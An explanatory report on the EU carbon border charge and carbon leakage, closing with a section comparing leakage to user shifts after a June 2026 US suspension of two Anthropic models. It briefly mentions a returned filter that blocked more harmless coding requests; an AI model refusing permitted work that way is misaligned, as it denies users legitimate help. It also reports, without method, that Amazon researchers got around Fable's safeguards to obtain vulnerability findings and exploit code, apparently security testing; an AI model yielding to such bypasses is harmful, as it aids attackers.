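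The importer converts the foreign payment into certificates at the yearly average certificate price. At €75.36, a payment of €20 replaces about 0.27 certificates. An independent certifier has to confirm that the mill paid the price and calculated it correctly. The importer can instead use a default carbon price for the country, which the Commission may publish from 2027. An importer that uses default emissions can only use the default price, because it can't claim an actual carbon price for emissions that nobody measured.

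The deduction also determines which government gets the money. If India charged its steelmakers more for carbon, the Indian treasury would collect revenue that would otherwise go to Europe, while the importer's total carbon cost would stay roughly the same. This gives exporting countries a financial reason to introduce their own carbon prices, but only for the emissions the EU charges for. In 2026 that is about a quarter of the emissions in the example, so the incentive is still fairly weak.

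### Buying and surrendering certificates

The Dutch company has until 30 September 2027 to declare its 2026 imports and surrender the certificates. The declaration lists the quantity imported, the embedded emissions and the number of certificates due after adjusting for free allocation and carbon prices paid abroad. Member states will sell the certificates on a common online platform from 1 February 2027. *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (Silva, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed these dates in November 2026.

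The company will pay the price for the quarter in which the steel arrived, so its February shipment costs €75.36 per certificate even if allowances are much more expensive by the time it pays. For imports from 2027 onwards, the certificate price will change every week. Importers can choose when to buy, but at the end of each quarter they must hold certificates for at least half of the emissions in the goods they have imported so far that year, after the adjustment for free allocation. The original law required 80%.

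An importer that has bought too many certificates for 2026 has until 31 October 2027 to ask the Commission to buy them back. The Commission will cancel any that remain on 1 November, without compensation. In later years, importers can keep unused certificates for longer, but the Commission will buy back only as many as the quarterly rule obliged them to purchase.

CBAM makes imported emissions more expensive but doesn't limit them, because certificates, unlike allowances, have no cap. If importers want to bring in twice as much steel, member states will sell them twice as many certificates.

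An importer that surrenders too few certificates faces the same penalty as a European plant that surrenders too few allowances. Mondaq (2026), a legal commentary site, gives the rate as €100 per missing tonne, adjusted for inflation. The importer must still surrender the missing certificates. National authorities use default values to calculate how many it should have surrendered, so a company that ignores the deadline may lose the benefit of a low-emission supplier. At the default value behind Smith's figure for Indian coil, 1,000 tonnes of coil would require about 3,370 certificates. An importer that surrendered none would face a penalty of about €337,000 before the inflation adjustment.

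The authorities can reduce the penalty if the mistake came from the mill, the verifier or the certifier of a foreign carbon price. An importer that exceeds 50 tonnes without authorisation normally faces a heavier penalty, calculated on everything it imported that year. Paying this heavier penalty settles its obligation for those goods.

### The first year

As of December 2026, importers have been incurring charges under CBAM for almost a year, but the EU has not yet collected any money. Companies have had to estimate the cost and build it into their contracts. Some of the information they needed came only after their goods had arrived, because the Commission publishes each quarter's price after the quarter ends.

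Some of the rules were also late. The Commission published its regulation on the free-allocation adjustment on 22 December 2025, ten days before the charge took effect. Accredited verifiers could not enter the CBAM registry until September 2026. In late 2025 the Commission planned to consult companies in the first quarter of 2026 about deductions for foreign carbon prices, and the final rules followed in November. For most of the year, a steel exporter in Turkey or India could not know exactly how much its customers could deduct for its domestic carbon costs. This mattered because Turkey is the second-largest supplier of CBAM goods to the EU by weight, according to Oral.

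The delays probably mattered less than they would have in a later year. With 97.5% of free allocation still in place, an importer of fairly clean steel owed a small fraction of the eventual charge. Importers of goods with high default values, such as Indian coil, had more to lose if their suppliers could not get a verifier in time.

The phase-out of free allocation is already under way. According to Silva, the industries under CBAM received about 54% of all free allowances between 2021 and 2025. From 2026 to 2030 they will receive about 211 million fewer than they would have without CBAM, worth some €16 billion at the first-quarter price. The withheld allowances will go to the Innovation Fund, an EU programme that finances clean technology. Silva also reports that emissions from European industry fell by 3.3% in 2025. CBAM can't explain much of that fall, because importers did not yet owe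 anything under it.

### Proposals still pending

In December 2025, shortly before the charge took effect, the Commission proposed extending it. From 2028, the main proposal would add 180 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium, including washing machines, industrial radiators and casting machines. At present, importers pay the charge on steel sheet but not on the steel in a finished washing machine. A European manufacturer therefore bears a carbon cost on its steel that a foreign one can avoid.

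For a washing machine with 30 kg of the steel in the example, the difference is about €1.20 in 2026 and €4.50 in 2034. This is small compared with the price of the machine, but it would matter more for products made mostly of metal. The Commission also wants to stop manufacturers from getting around the charge by shipping goods in a slightly more finished form.

According to the accounting firm EY (2025), the package would also count offcuts of steel and aluminium from factories as an input with embedded emissions, so that a producer could not melt down newly made metal and declare the result almost carbon-free. It would tighten the rules against avoidance and make the emission values for imported electricity more accurate.

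CBAM does not protect European producers' exports, even though producers lose their free allowances on the goods they export too. A separate proposal, the Temporary Decarbonisation Fund, would repay producers part of their carbon costs on goods that compete with cheaper, dirtier alternatives outside the EU.

The Commission's report on the carbon market, dated 9 November 2026, still presented the extension to 180 products and the fund as proposals. Both need the approval of the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law.

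Free allocation is also under review. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on 17 July, would revise the carbon market. Neder notes that both the proposal and the draft response from Peter Liese, who leads the Parliament's work on it, would direct more allowance revenue to industry. Liese argues that companies need the money to cut their emissions. If the final law gives more free allowances to producers of goods covered by CBAM, the charge on imports will have to be lower, for the same reason that it now has to rise.

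### What the design presupposes

CBAM depends on a domestic carbon price, a measurable quantity, a customs checkpoint and a liable importer. For steel and cement, the EU already had these or could create them fairly easily.

The certificate price follows the price at the regular auctions where European companies bid for emission allowances, so the Commission doesn't have to decide what a tonne of imported CO2 should cost. To judge whether the charge is fair, an importer can compare its bill with that of a European plant, and an exporting country can compare its own carbon price with Europe's. If the EU banned coal-fired steelmaking instead of pricing its emissions, it would have no such price to charge at the border.

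The mechanism can use one unit, the tonne of CO2, for every product and country because a tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. Engineers can calculate a plant's emissions from its fuel and raw materials, and a verifier can check the result against the plant's records. If a producer refuses to cooperate, the Commission can estimate a default value from national averages. The process takes a lot of paperwork, but there is little dispute about what it should measure.

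Steel arrives at a port with a product code, a weight and a country of origin, and customs officers can refuse to let it in. Electricity is harder to charge because it doesn't pass through a customs checkpoint. For some electricity imports, the EU treats the company that reserves capacity on a cross-border power line as the importer and measures the flow by the hour. But where a neighbouring country's electricity market is integrated with the EU's, a computer system matches orders and allocates line capacity together, which may leave no practical way to apply the charge. The EU can then exempt the country's electricity if the country meets a list of conditions, including steps towards a carbon price equivalent to the EU's by 2030. If the country fails to meet them, the Commission can remove it from the integrated market and require companies to reserve line capacity separately, which gives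 the EU a transaction to charge again.

The EU can't fine a steel mill in India, so it makes a company or customs representative within its jurisdiction responsible for the mill's emissions. That party has a tax record, assets and an authorisation that the authorities can revoke. Heavy industrial goods suit this arrangement because relatively few companies import most of them. The 50-tonne threshold lets the authorities concentrate on those companies and ignore almost everyone else, including households that order small amounts from abroad.

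## How much leakage a border charge can stop

Economists who model border charges expect them to prevent some carbon leakage, but usually less than half of it. Importers will make their first CBAM payments in 2027, so there are no European data to test these forecasts against. The models still show which kinds of leakage a border charge can and can't prevent.

### Forecasts with and without a border charge

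Chen and colleagues combined 217 forecasts from 25 studies of carbon markets. The leakage rates averaged 27% and ranged from −8% to 90%. Other things equal, a border adjustment lowered the forecast by about 8 percentage points. At the average rate, a policy that cuts emissions at home by 10 million tonnes would raise emissions abroad by 2.7 million tonnes without a border charge and by about 1.9 million with one, so the charge would stop a little under a third of the leakage. This estimate is rough because some of the forecasts behind the average already include a border charge or a similar measure.

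Leakage also falls when the policy covers more countries. For every additional 10% of world emissions covered, the forecast leakage rate fell by almost 5 percentage points. In one of the studies, leakage through lost competitiveness would drop from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013), found less leakage. Its 310 forecasts, also from 25 studies, averaged 14% without a border charge and 6% with one. Holding other assumptions constant, Branger and Quirion estimated that the charge cuts leakage by 6 percentage points, or a little over 40% of the average without a charge.

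Chen and colleagues suggest that their average is higher because their sample includes many models of single industries or energy markets, which gave leakage rates about 17 percentage points higher than models of the whole economy. This explanation is tentative because Branger and Quirion found the opposite pattern in their sample.

The two reviews agree fairly well on the effect of a border charge, but the studies they cover are not very independent of one another. Fourteen of Branger and Quirion's 25 studies came from one special issue of a journal, and nearly all the whole-economy models used the same trade database. Branger and Quirion point out that modellers can adjust their settings after comparing their results with published ones, which may make the results converge.

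The averages also hide a large difference between types of model. Monjon and Quirion (2010), in *Addressing leakage in the EU ETS*, reviewed forecasts for single industries and for whole economies:

| What the model covers | What the border measure covers | Leakage without it | Leakage with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel industry | Imports and exports | 40% | −31% |
| Cement industry | Imports and exports | 25% | −2% or 4%, depending on the rate |
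| Whole economy (Kuik and Hofkes) | Imports | 11% | 8% or 10%, depending on the rate |
| Whole economy (Manders and Veenendaal) | Imports | 3.3% | −1.4% |
| Whole economy (Manders and Veenendaal) | Imports and exports | 3.3% | −2.8% |

In the steel model, the border measure more than eliminates leakage. Steelmakers in countries without a carbon price lose sales, so they emit less than they would have with no climate policy. The whole-economy models show a much smaller change, of 1 to 6 points. They include leakage through cheaper fossil fuel, which a border charge on goods does not affect.

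### Why forecasts exceed measurements

Most of the European trade studies found no leakage, but they measured the effects of a different policy from the one behind the forecasts of 14% or 27%. Modellers often simulate a carbon price that companies pay in full, whereas European manufacturers received most of their allowances free and the price was low for years.

A whole-economy model adds up changes in trade, fuel prices and incomes around the world. But a study of cement imports can't detect any extra coal burned in Asia when lower European demand makes coal cheaper.

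The forecasts also depend heavily on how readily customers switch between domestic and foreign versions of a product. Modellers represent this with a number called the Armington elasticity. If it is 2, a 1% rise in the relative price of European steel cuts its sales relative to foreign steel by about 2%. Branger and Quirion found that higher values led to higher leakage. Most models leave out transport costs, which probably exaggerates leakage for cement.

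Other simplifications make the forecasts too low. Many models assume that companies can't move capital abroad, which rules out the investment leakage that researchers have found in Germany, Italy and China. The gap between forecasts and measurements doesn't prove the models wrong, but nobody has yet tested them under the conditions they describe.

### Exports from the EU

CBAM applies to steel that enters the EU, but not to European steel sold elsewhere. A European mill with a benchmark of 1.5 allowances per tonne of steel loses 2.5% of its free allocation in 2026, which costs it €2.83 per tonne at the first-quarter certificate price of €75.36. By 2034 it will have lost the whole allocation, which would cost €113 per tonne at the same price. Foreign competitors will bear a similar cost on steel they sell in the EU, but may pay nothing on steel they sell in Egypt or Brazil.

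This gap could be as large as the one CBAM closes. In one model that Monjon and Quirion review, European climate policy reduced output in energy-intensive and export-oriented industries by 1.69%. A charge on imports limited the loss to 1.23%, a rebate on exports to 0.58%, and both together to 0.11%. These figures measure lost output, not leakage. In Manders and Veenendaal's model, an export rebate reduced leakage almost as much as an import charge.

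The Commission's proposed remedy is the Temporary Decarbonisation Fund. According to ICAP's *EU CBAM enters compliance phase and outlines path ahead*, a news item from an international forum on carbon markets, the fund would receive 25% of CBAM revenue in 2028 and 2029 and support companies that invest in cutting their emissions. In July 2026 the Parliament's environment committee backed the idea of a fund for companies in export markets (European Parliament's *MEPs strengthen the EU’s carbon border adjustment mechanism and close loopholes* (2026)). The Commission's version covers only goods made in 2026 and 2027, when exporters lose the fewest free allowances. The Commission would leave the much larger costs of the 2030s to a later review.

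*The EU ETS at a Turning Point* (Janssen, Peichert and colleagues, 2026) proposes temporary export support based on a benchmark. If the payment doesn't depend on a plant's own emissions, the plant still saves the full carbon price for every tonne it cuts. The difficulty is that world trade rules restrict export subsidies. Monjon and Quirion warn that a rebate based on the higher emissions of foreign producers would be hard to defend, since it would pay the average European exporter more than its carbon cost.

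### Finished goods made from covered materials

A foreign manufacturer can avoid the charge on steel by turning it into a product that CBAM doesn't cover. On 1 December 2026 the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, provisionally agreed to close part of this gap. From 2028 CBAM would cover 417 more products made largely of steel or aluminium. The Commission had proposed 180, and Silva (2026), in *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause*, reports that the Parliament had wanted 457. Both institutions still have to adopt the deal formally.

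EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) lists three conditions for including a product in the mechanism (CBAM). Carbon must account for at least 5% of the product's cost, imports must supply at least 10% of the EU market, and production must emit at least 150,000 tonnes of CO2. The extension would raise the annual value of imports covered by CBAM from €111 billion to €265 billion.

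Some products will stay off the list of goods the border charge covers even though they face a real risk of leakage. A product can be left off because carbon makes up only 4% of its cost, but foreign manufacturers then keep that 4% advantage. A product with a much higher carbon cost can also be left off because few companies import it today, although more expensive European steel could lead more companies to do so.

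The extension does nothing for food producers that pay more for fertiliser. Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz (2024) report in *The European Union's CBAM* that the Commission, in its impact assessment, expected makers of food, vehicles and household appliances to be worse off under CBAM because their materials would cost more. Extending the charge to every affected product would be difficult. Janssen and colleagues prefer to keep CBAM focused on fairly uniform materials because complex products are harder to assess and more likely to cause trade disputes.

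The deal also allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" that would harm the EU's internal market, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). During an exemption, European producers would still pay for their emissions while competing with imports exempt from the border charge, unless the EU restored the producers' free allowances.

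### Shuffling by foreign producers

Foreign companies could also reduce their customers' bills through resource shuffling. Suppose a country makes 100 million tonnes of steel a year, including 20 million from mills that melt scrap and emit little CO2. If European customers buy 5 million tonnes, the scrap mills can supply all of it, and the country's emissions stay the same.

The Commission's impact assessment cited an estimate that shuffling could affect up to 80% of covered goods, which is an upper limit rather than a prediction. According to Mehling and colleagues, the Commission left shuffling out of its main model because it was too uncertain to quantify. This probably makes the Commission's forecast for CBAM too optimistic.

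Mehling and colleagues also cite research suggesting that avoidance essentially cancelled out the benefit of California's charge on imported electricity. The evidence is less clear, because importers reported far more emissions than they would have if they could shuffle freely. Steel may also be harder to shuffle than electricity, since customers need particular grades that the cleanest mills may not make.

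The EU could prevent shuffling between mills by charging all steel from a country at the same rate, but then no mill could lower its customers' bills by cutting its emissions. Another model in Monjon and Quirion's review has a similar trade-off. A charge based on average European emissions protected European output better, while one based on foreign producers' own emissions reduced emissions abroad more.

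### Understated emissions

A mill can also report less CO2 than it emits. If it leaves out 0.2 tonnes per tonne of steel, its customers save about €15 per tonne of steel at the first-quarter price. There is no good measure yet of how common this will be, because the first verified declarations are not due until 2027.

The mark-up on most default values will rise from 10% in 2026 to 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, according to ICAP. The mark-up for fertilisers is only 1%. A higher mark-up gives high-emission producers more to gain from falsely reporting their emissions.

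The December deal would make it easier to trace goods and act against abuse. Janssen and colleagues also recommend that customs and climate authorities share data and look for unusual trade patterns. They expect more companies to reroute goods, change product codes or move minor processing steps as the gap between European and foreign carbon prices widens.

### Cheaper fossil fuel abroad

No charge on imported goods can stop other countries from burning the coal, oil and gas that Europe no longer buys. Mehling and colleagues suggest that CBAM could make this worse, because ending the free allocation of emission allowances raises the cost of using fuel in Europe. The extra effect may be small, since the cap on emissions limits how much fuel European industry can burn whether or not its allowances are free.

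Most whole-economy models attribute more leakage to this channel than to competition between firms. Chen and colleagues found only two studies in their sample that estimated the channel's leakage separately, and in both it was smaller than leakage through trade. But those studies covered regional carbon markets within one country and left out the world fuel market, so they provide little evidence about the EU.

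The proposed remedies, such as a tax on extraction, would reduce the supply of fuel so that its price fell less. The EU imports most of its oil and gas, so taxing its own producers wouldn't achieve much. One study reviewed by Chen and colleagues therefore stresses the need to bring fuel-exporting countries into climate agreements.

### The dispute over fairness and trade law

On 25 September 2026 the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed to set up a panel on Russia's complaint against CBAM, according to *Panel to review EU carbon border adjustment mechanism and emissions trading scheme* (Ziegler, 2026). The EU had objected to Russia's first request in July (EUROMETAL, *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request*, 2026). The panel will also examine an alleged export subsidy in the EU carbon market, and its findings on that could affect any plan to support European exporters.

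Russia's economy ministry calls CBAM discriminatory, saying it restricts competitive imports and gives European producers an artificial advantage (Фещук, 2026, *РФ обратилась в ВТО, чтобы разрешить спор по углеродному регулированию ЕС*). Under WTO rules, a country may not treat one member's goods worse than "like" goods from another, or tax imports more heavily than like domestic goods. The difficulty is deciding which goods count as "like". Two steel coils can be identical even if one mill emitted twice as much CO2 as the other. If a WTO panel compares only the coils, a higher charge on one would look discriminatory.

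The EU can reply that the same formula applies to every mill and that importers pay what a European producer with the same emissions would pay. If the panel still found a breach, the EU could invoke the general exceptions in trade law, which cover measures that protect life and health or conserve exhaustible natural resources. It would then have to show that CBAM doesn't discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protection.

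The credit for foreign carbon prices and the link to free allocation would help the EU's case. The mark-up on default values would be harder to defend, because European plants pay for their monitored emissions with no mark-up. Opponents can also argue that the EU has little evidence of the leakage that CBAM is supposed to prevent. Mehling and colleagues note that the EU considers CBAM lawful but that prominent scholars think a breach may be difficult to avoid.

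India and China have political objections as well as legal ones. At the UN climate summit in December 2023, they joined Brazil and South Africa in asking to discuss "unilateral and coercive" trade measures. India later said it intended to challenge CBAM at the WTO, while China proposed talks in the WTO's environment committee.

Their best argument is that CBAM is unfair. The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own climate policy, but CBAM gives credit only for an explicit carbon price. A steelmaker whose government cuts emissions through regulation therefore pays to comply and may still owe the full charge on its remaining emissions. The EU keeps the revenue, even when the exporting country is poor. Branger and Quirion found that border charges shift part of the cost of climate policy to countries outside it. Worldwide economic welfare, not counting the benefits of a better climate,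 fell in the studies that reported it.

The best argument for CBAM is that the alternatives are worse for the climate or for European producers. Without it, the EU would have to keep giving away allowances or let dirtier imports undercut companies that pay for their emissions. CBAM also charges foreign producers only for goods they sell in Europe, and cleaner producers pay less even if their government has no climate policy.

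This is a good defence of charging for emissions, but not of every detail of CBAM. Overcharging small producers that can't afford verification does little for the climate, and the EU could answer part of the fairness complaint by returning revenue to poorer exporting countries. It instead proposed using the money to cover administrative costs and repay pandemic debt.

The United States has sought easier terms through trade negotiations. In a joint statement with the US in August 2025, the European Commission acknowledged American concerns about small and medium-sized companies and committed to work on further flexibility in applying CBAM, but it did not promise an exemption. Exempting the US, which has no national carbon price, would strengthen the argument that CBAM treats trading partners unequally.

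### Carbon pricing in other countries

CBAM's effects on leakage, exports and shuffling are all still forecasts, but foreign governments began to respond before any importer owed money. Mehling and colleagues argue that this response could matter more than the leakage CBAM prevents. Governments have an incentive to respond because importers can deduct carbon prices paid abroad from what they owe under CBAM.

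The clearest evidence that CBAM encourages carbon pricing elsewhere comes from Turkey and Taiwan. Turkey's economic programme for 2024–2026 promised a national carbon market compatible with CBAM, and the EU now recognises that market. In Taiwan, CBAM contributed to a 2023 law on carbon pricing that also provides for a border charge. China decided to extend its carbon market to match the industries under CBAM. Mehling and colleagues also cite press reports that name CBAM as a reason for carbon pricing plans in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Morocco, Thailand, Ukraine, Vietnam and Russia.

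Border charges are also spreading. The UK plans to introduce its own in 2027. HMRC's *Draft legislation* (2026), published in November, would exempt goods from countries whose carbon markets are linked to the UK's. This gives trading partners a reason to link theirs.

This evidence doesn't show how much of the change CBAM caused. Many governments had been working on carbon pricing for years, often with help from the World Bank, and officials may find it convenient to blame the EU for an unpopular policy. CBAM probably influenced the timing and design of some schemes, but there is no reliable estimate of how many would exist without it.

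A new scheme may also do little to reduce emissions. A government could rename an existing fuel tax as a carbon price or quietly refund the money to its exporters. Mehling and colleagues warned in 2024 that some countries might charge only for exports to the EU, but the November 2026 rules on deductions exclude schemes that do this.

Carbon pricing in other countries could add much to the effect of a border charge. Mehling and colleagues cite estimates that CBAM covers between 0.15% and 0.6% of world emissions, and calculate that planned schemes in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Turkey and Vietnam, along with the extension of China's scheme, could cover another 12.5%. If the relationship between coverage and leakage that Chen and colleagues found in model forecasts held for these schemes, the added coverage would lower the leakage rate by about 6 percentage points, roughly as much as a border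 charge does directly. That would require carbon prices high enough to change what companies do, and prices in China's pilot markets were very low.

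## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and where its users went

Researchers and companies have warned for years that restrictions in one country would push AI into others. As with carbon leakage, these forecasts came before anyone could measure the effect. In June 2026 a US government order led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for 19 days, which gave a rare chance to see where users go. In the available data, use of one Chinese model family rose substantially, but most of that rise probably had other causes.

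### Predictions that AI would move abroad

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that an enforced worldwide pause on large training runs could significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but that a pause only in Western countries would have ambiguous effects. Christiano expected that some development would move to countries with laxer rules and that, if chip production continued, developers would use the additional hardware to catch up quickly after the pause.

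OpenAI made a more commercial version of the argument in March 2025, in its proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan. It listed "regulatory arbitrage" among China's advantages, by which it meant that Chinese developers would benefit if individual American states passed their own AI laws. OpenAI was asking for relief from those laws, so it stood to gain if the White House believed the prediction.

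Gilad Abiri replies to arguments of this kind in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly, a country that gives up safety rules to protect it gains very little. Abiri also argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty.

The reply is more convincing about the value of a lead than about leakage. A small gap between American and Chinese models makes deregulation less worthwhile, but it also makes switching easier for users when their government takes an American model away. All three authors are also mainly concerned with where companies develop AI, whereas the June order mostly affected who could use it.

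### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic put Fable on general sale with safeguards that block dangerous requests, and released Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack.

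Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June. The order required a licence for any export or transfer of the two models, including to foreign nationals inside the United States (the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

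The order treated online access to a model as an export. This was new, because the department had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. An American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply with the order by disabling both models for all customers, even though the order did not tell it to cut off Americans. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

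Anthropic disputed the need for the order. In its own tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It still matters for leakage, because if a Chinese model can already do what worries the government, that part of the risk moves with any user who switches to it.

On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos again. It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable returned the next day.

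### Differences from a domestic suspension

Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures, classifies the order as an export ban. The order was meant to keep a capability away from foreigners, and Americans lost access only as a side effect. A domestic suspension would instead aim to stop the activity itself, so the government would have to worry about its own residents turning to foreign services.

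The order also covered only two models. Anthropic kept selling all its others, including Claude Opus 4.8, which had been its strongest widely available model until three days earlier. OpenAI and Google kept selling theirs too. This was like closing one new furnace while the company's older furnaces and its domestic rivals kept running, so customers could find a replacement without importing one.

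Users also had reason to expect a short suspension, because Anthropic called it a misunderstanding and said it was trying to restore access as soon as possible. A company that expects its supplier back within weeks has little reason to rebuild its software around a foreign model. All of this suggests that a broad, lasting suspension would cause more leakage in use than the June order did.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

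The most detailed public figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can send requests to hundreds of AI models through a single connection. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post on the suspension, grouped OpenRouter's models by company and added up each company's weekly prompt tokens, which measure the text users send to a model but not its answers. OpenRouter's total rose from about 29 trillion prompt tokens in the week of Fable's release to 32 trillion two weeks later. The table converts the post's percentages into tokens.

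| Company | Share, 9–15 June | Share, 23–29 June | Change in weekly tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 20.7% | 17.6% | −0.3 trillion |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.9% | 4.5% | +0.6 trillion |
| Google (US) | 8.7% | 7.3% | −0.2 trillion |
| Z.ai, maker of GLM (China) | about 1.3% | 6.7% | +1.8 trillion |
| DeepSeek (China) | 24.5% | 22.1% | about 0 |
| Xiaomi (China) | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.7 trillion |
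| MiniMax (China) | 15.6% | 11.3% | −0.9 trillion |
| Tencent (China) | 13.2% | 10.6% | −0.4 trillion |

Anthropic's traffic fell from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion tokens a week, and the post concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost. The post's weekly figures count GLM as starting from zero, which would make its gain about 2.1 trillion tokens, more than six times Anthropic's loss. But the post's daily figures show an older model, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion tokens a day before the order. That reduces the gain to about 1.8 trillion, between five and six times Anthropic's loss.

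With these numbers, the leakage formula gives a rate of more than 500%. Users who left Anthropic could have produced that only if they had started sending several times as much text. If 0.3 trillion tokens is a fair measure of what Anthropic lost, most of GLM's new traffic must have come from elsewhere.

Fable might have kept growing without the order, so the suspension may have diverted more traffic than the fall in Anthropic's totals shows. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7% share of a larger market, it would have had about 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, or 1 trillion more than it did. Even if all of that extra trillion had gone to GLM, it would explain only a little over half of GLM's gain. To explain all of it, Anthropic's share would have had to reach about 23%. That is possible for a company that had just released an outstanding model, so the traffic totals alone can't rule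 out that GLM's whole gain came from diverted Anthropic traffic.

The choice of starting week also matters, because the week of 9–15 June includes Fable's launch, when people were trying it out. In the week before, Anthropic had 19.1% of about 24 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.6 trillion. By late June, with Fable suspended, Anthropic's traffic was more than a fifth higher than in that pre-launch week.

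MiniMax, which faced no government order, lost almost three times as many tokens as Anthropic, although the post suggests that only Anthropic lost traffic. The five Chinese companies had about two-thirds of OpenRouter's traffic both before and after the suspension began. Some of GLM's gain therefore probably came from other Chinese models, and users who switch from MiniMax to GLM are not leakage from an American suspension. OpenAI's gain was about twice Anthropic's loss, which is consistent with some Fable users moving to another American company.

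The percentages are also less exact than they look. The eight companies' shares add up to nearly 100% in the first two weeks of June, which leaves almost nothing for other companies on the marketplace, but only 95% in the last week. The early totals may have left out companies with little traffic, including GLM. If so, Anthropic's share fell by slightly less than the post reports.

### Other explanations for GLM's growth

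Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by more than 30% on Monday, 15 June, after the release. According to the blog post, Z.ai announced the model on 16 June and made it available for download the next day. The model was cheap and did well in coding tests, so it would have attracted users even without the order.

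The release of GLM-5.2 seems to have raised GLM's traffic more than the order did, though the daily figures are only a rough test. After Fable disappeared on Friday evening, GLM's traffic fell to 42 billion tokens on Saturday and 36 billion on Sunday. It should have risen immediately if the order had sent Fable's users straight to GLM. On Monday, a working day, it was 50 billion, still below the usual 63 billion. It jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday and 600 billion on Wednesday, as GLM-5.2 came out, then settled at around 330 billion a day.

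This is good evidence that the release triggered the jump, but it doesn't show that the order had no effect. Some Fable users may have been waiting for a decent substitute, and Z.ai took advantage of the moment in its marketing by contrasting its downloadable model with models that "suddenly become unavailable". It is also odd that most of Tuesday's increase went to the old GLM-5.1. The post cannot establish whether developers were trying it out or their software was sending requests there automatically.

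An earlier case shows that a model release can shift market share without an American suspension. The research organisation RAND estimated that Chinese models' share of the global market rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in the post.

Chinese models were also gaining on OpenRouter long before June. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that they had led for 30 consecutive weeks by 22 November, so the run began around the beginning of May, six weeks before the order. A chart from the financial news site Wallstreetcn shows that among American companies, Chinese models' share of OpenRouter tokens overtook that of American models in March and reached about 58% in the summer, three times its level in mid-January. It briefly reached 63% in the first week of July,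 just as Fable was coming back.

OpenRouter's own *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows the same trend over a longer period, with the share of tokens going to open-weight (downloadable) models rising from 31% in early December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026. Many of these models are Chinese. OpenRouter attributes the change to better open-weight models and the spread of AI agents, which call a model many times per task, so its price matters more. Since the share kept rising for months after Fable's return, the suspension can't be the main reason for the increase.

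In early December, GLM's three most prominent models handled nearly 18 trillion tokens a week, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. If the marketplace's weekly total was still close to late November's 250 trillion, GLM's share was about 7%, much the same as in late June. Users who had only needed a stopgap would have gone back to Fable, so a steady share could mean that GLM had won most of its customers on price and quality, or that people who came because of the suspension found no reason to leave.

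Fable had also been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have built products that depended on it. For this reason, the research firm Forrester, cited in the blog post, expected Anthropic's direct losses to be limited. After a year on the market, Fable would have had far more users to lose, although many would have found it harder to switch.

#### Who uses OpenRouter

OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to change models, so they should switch more readily than people who subscribe to a single company's chatbot. They are also sensitive to price. Closed models such as Anthropic's account for less than a quarter of the tokens used there but nearly three-quarters of the spending. OpenRouter acknowledges that it "isn't the whole market", and most people who use Claude do so through Anthropic's own apps or large cloud providers.

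Token counts can also be misleading when users switch between companies. In a comparison cited in the blog post, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 each used just over 40,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5 used 16,000. If those figures hold for ordinary work, moving a job from Opus to GLM barely changes its token count, but moving it to GPT-5.5 cuts the count by about 60%. OpenRouter's traffic would then understate how many users moved to another American model.

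### What happened to Fable's users

The traffic totals can't show what individual users did. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) comes closer by following 297 software developers who had used Fable in its first three days. Developers propose changes on the code-sharing site GitHub through "pull requests", and Anthropic's coding tool can add a line to these naming the model it used.

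While Fable was available, 82.3% of the developers' pull requests with a Claude label named it. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. When these developers kept using Claude, they mostly switched to Anthropic's next-best model. Only 26.9% of the labelled pull requests named Fable in the two weeks after it returned. Habit is one possible reason, but Fable also came back with stricter usage limits and a filter that blocked more harmless coding requests, and Anthropic had released another new model the day before Fable's return.

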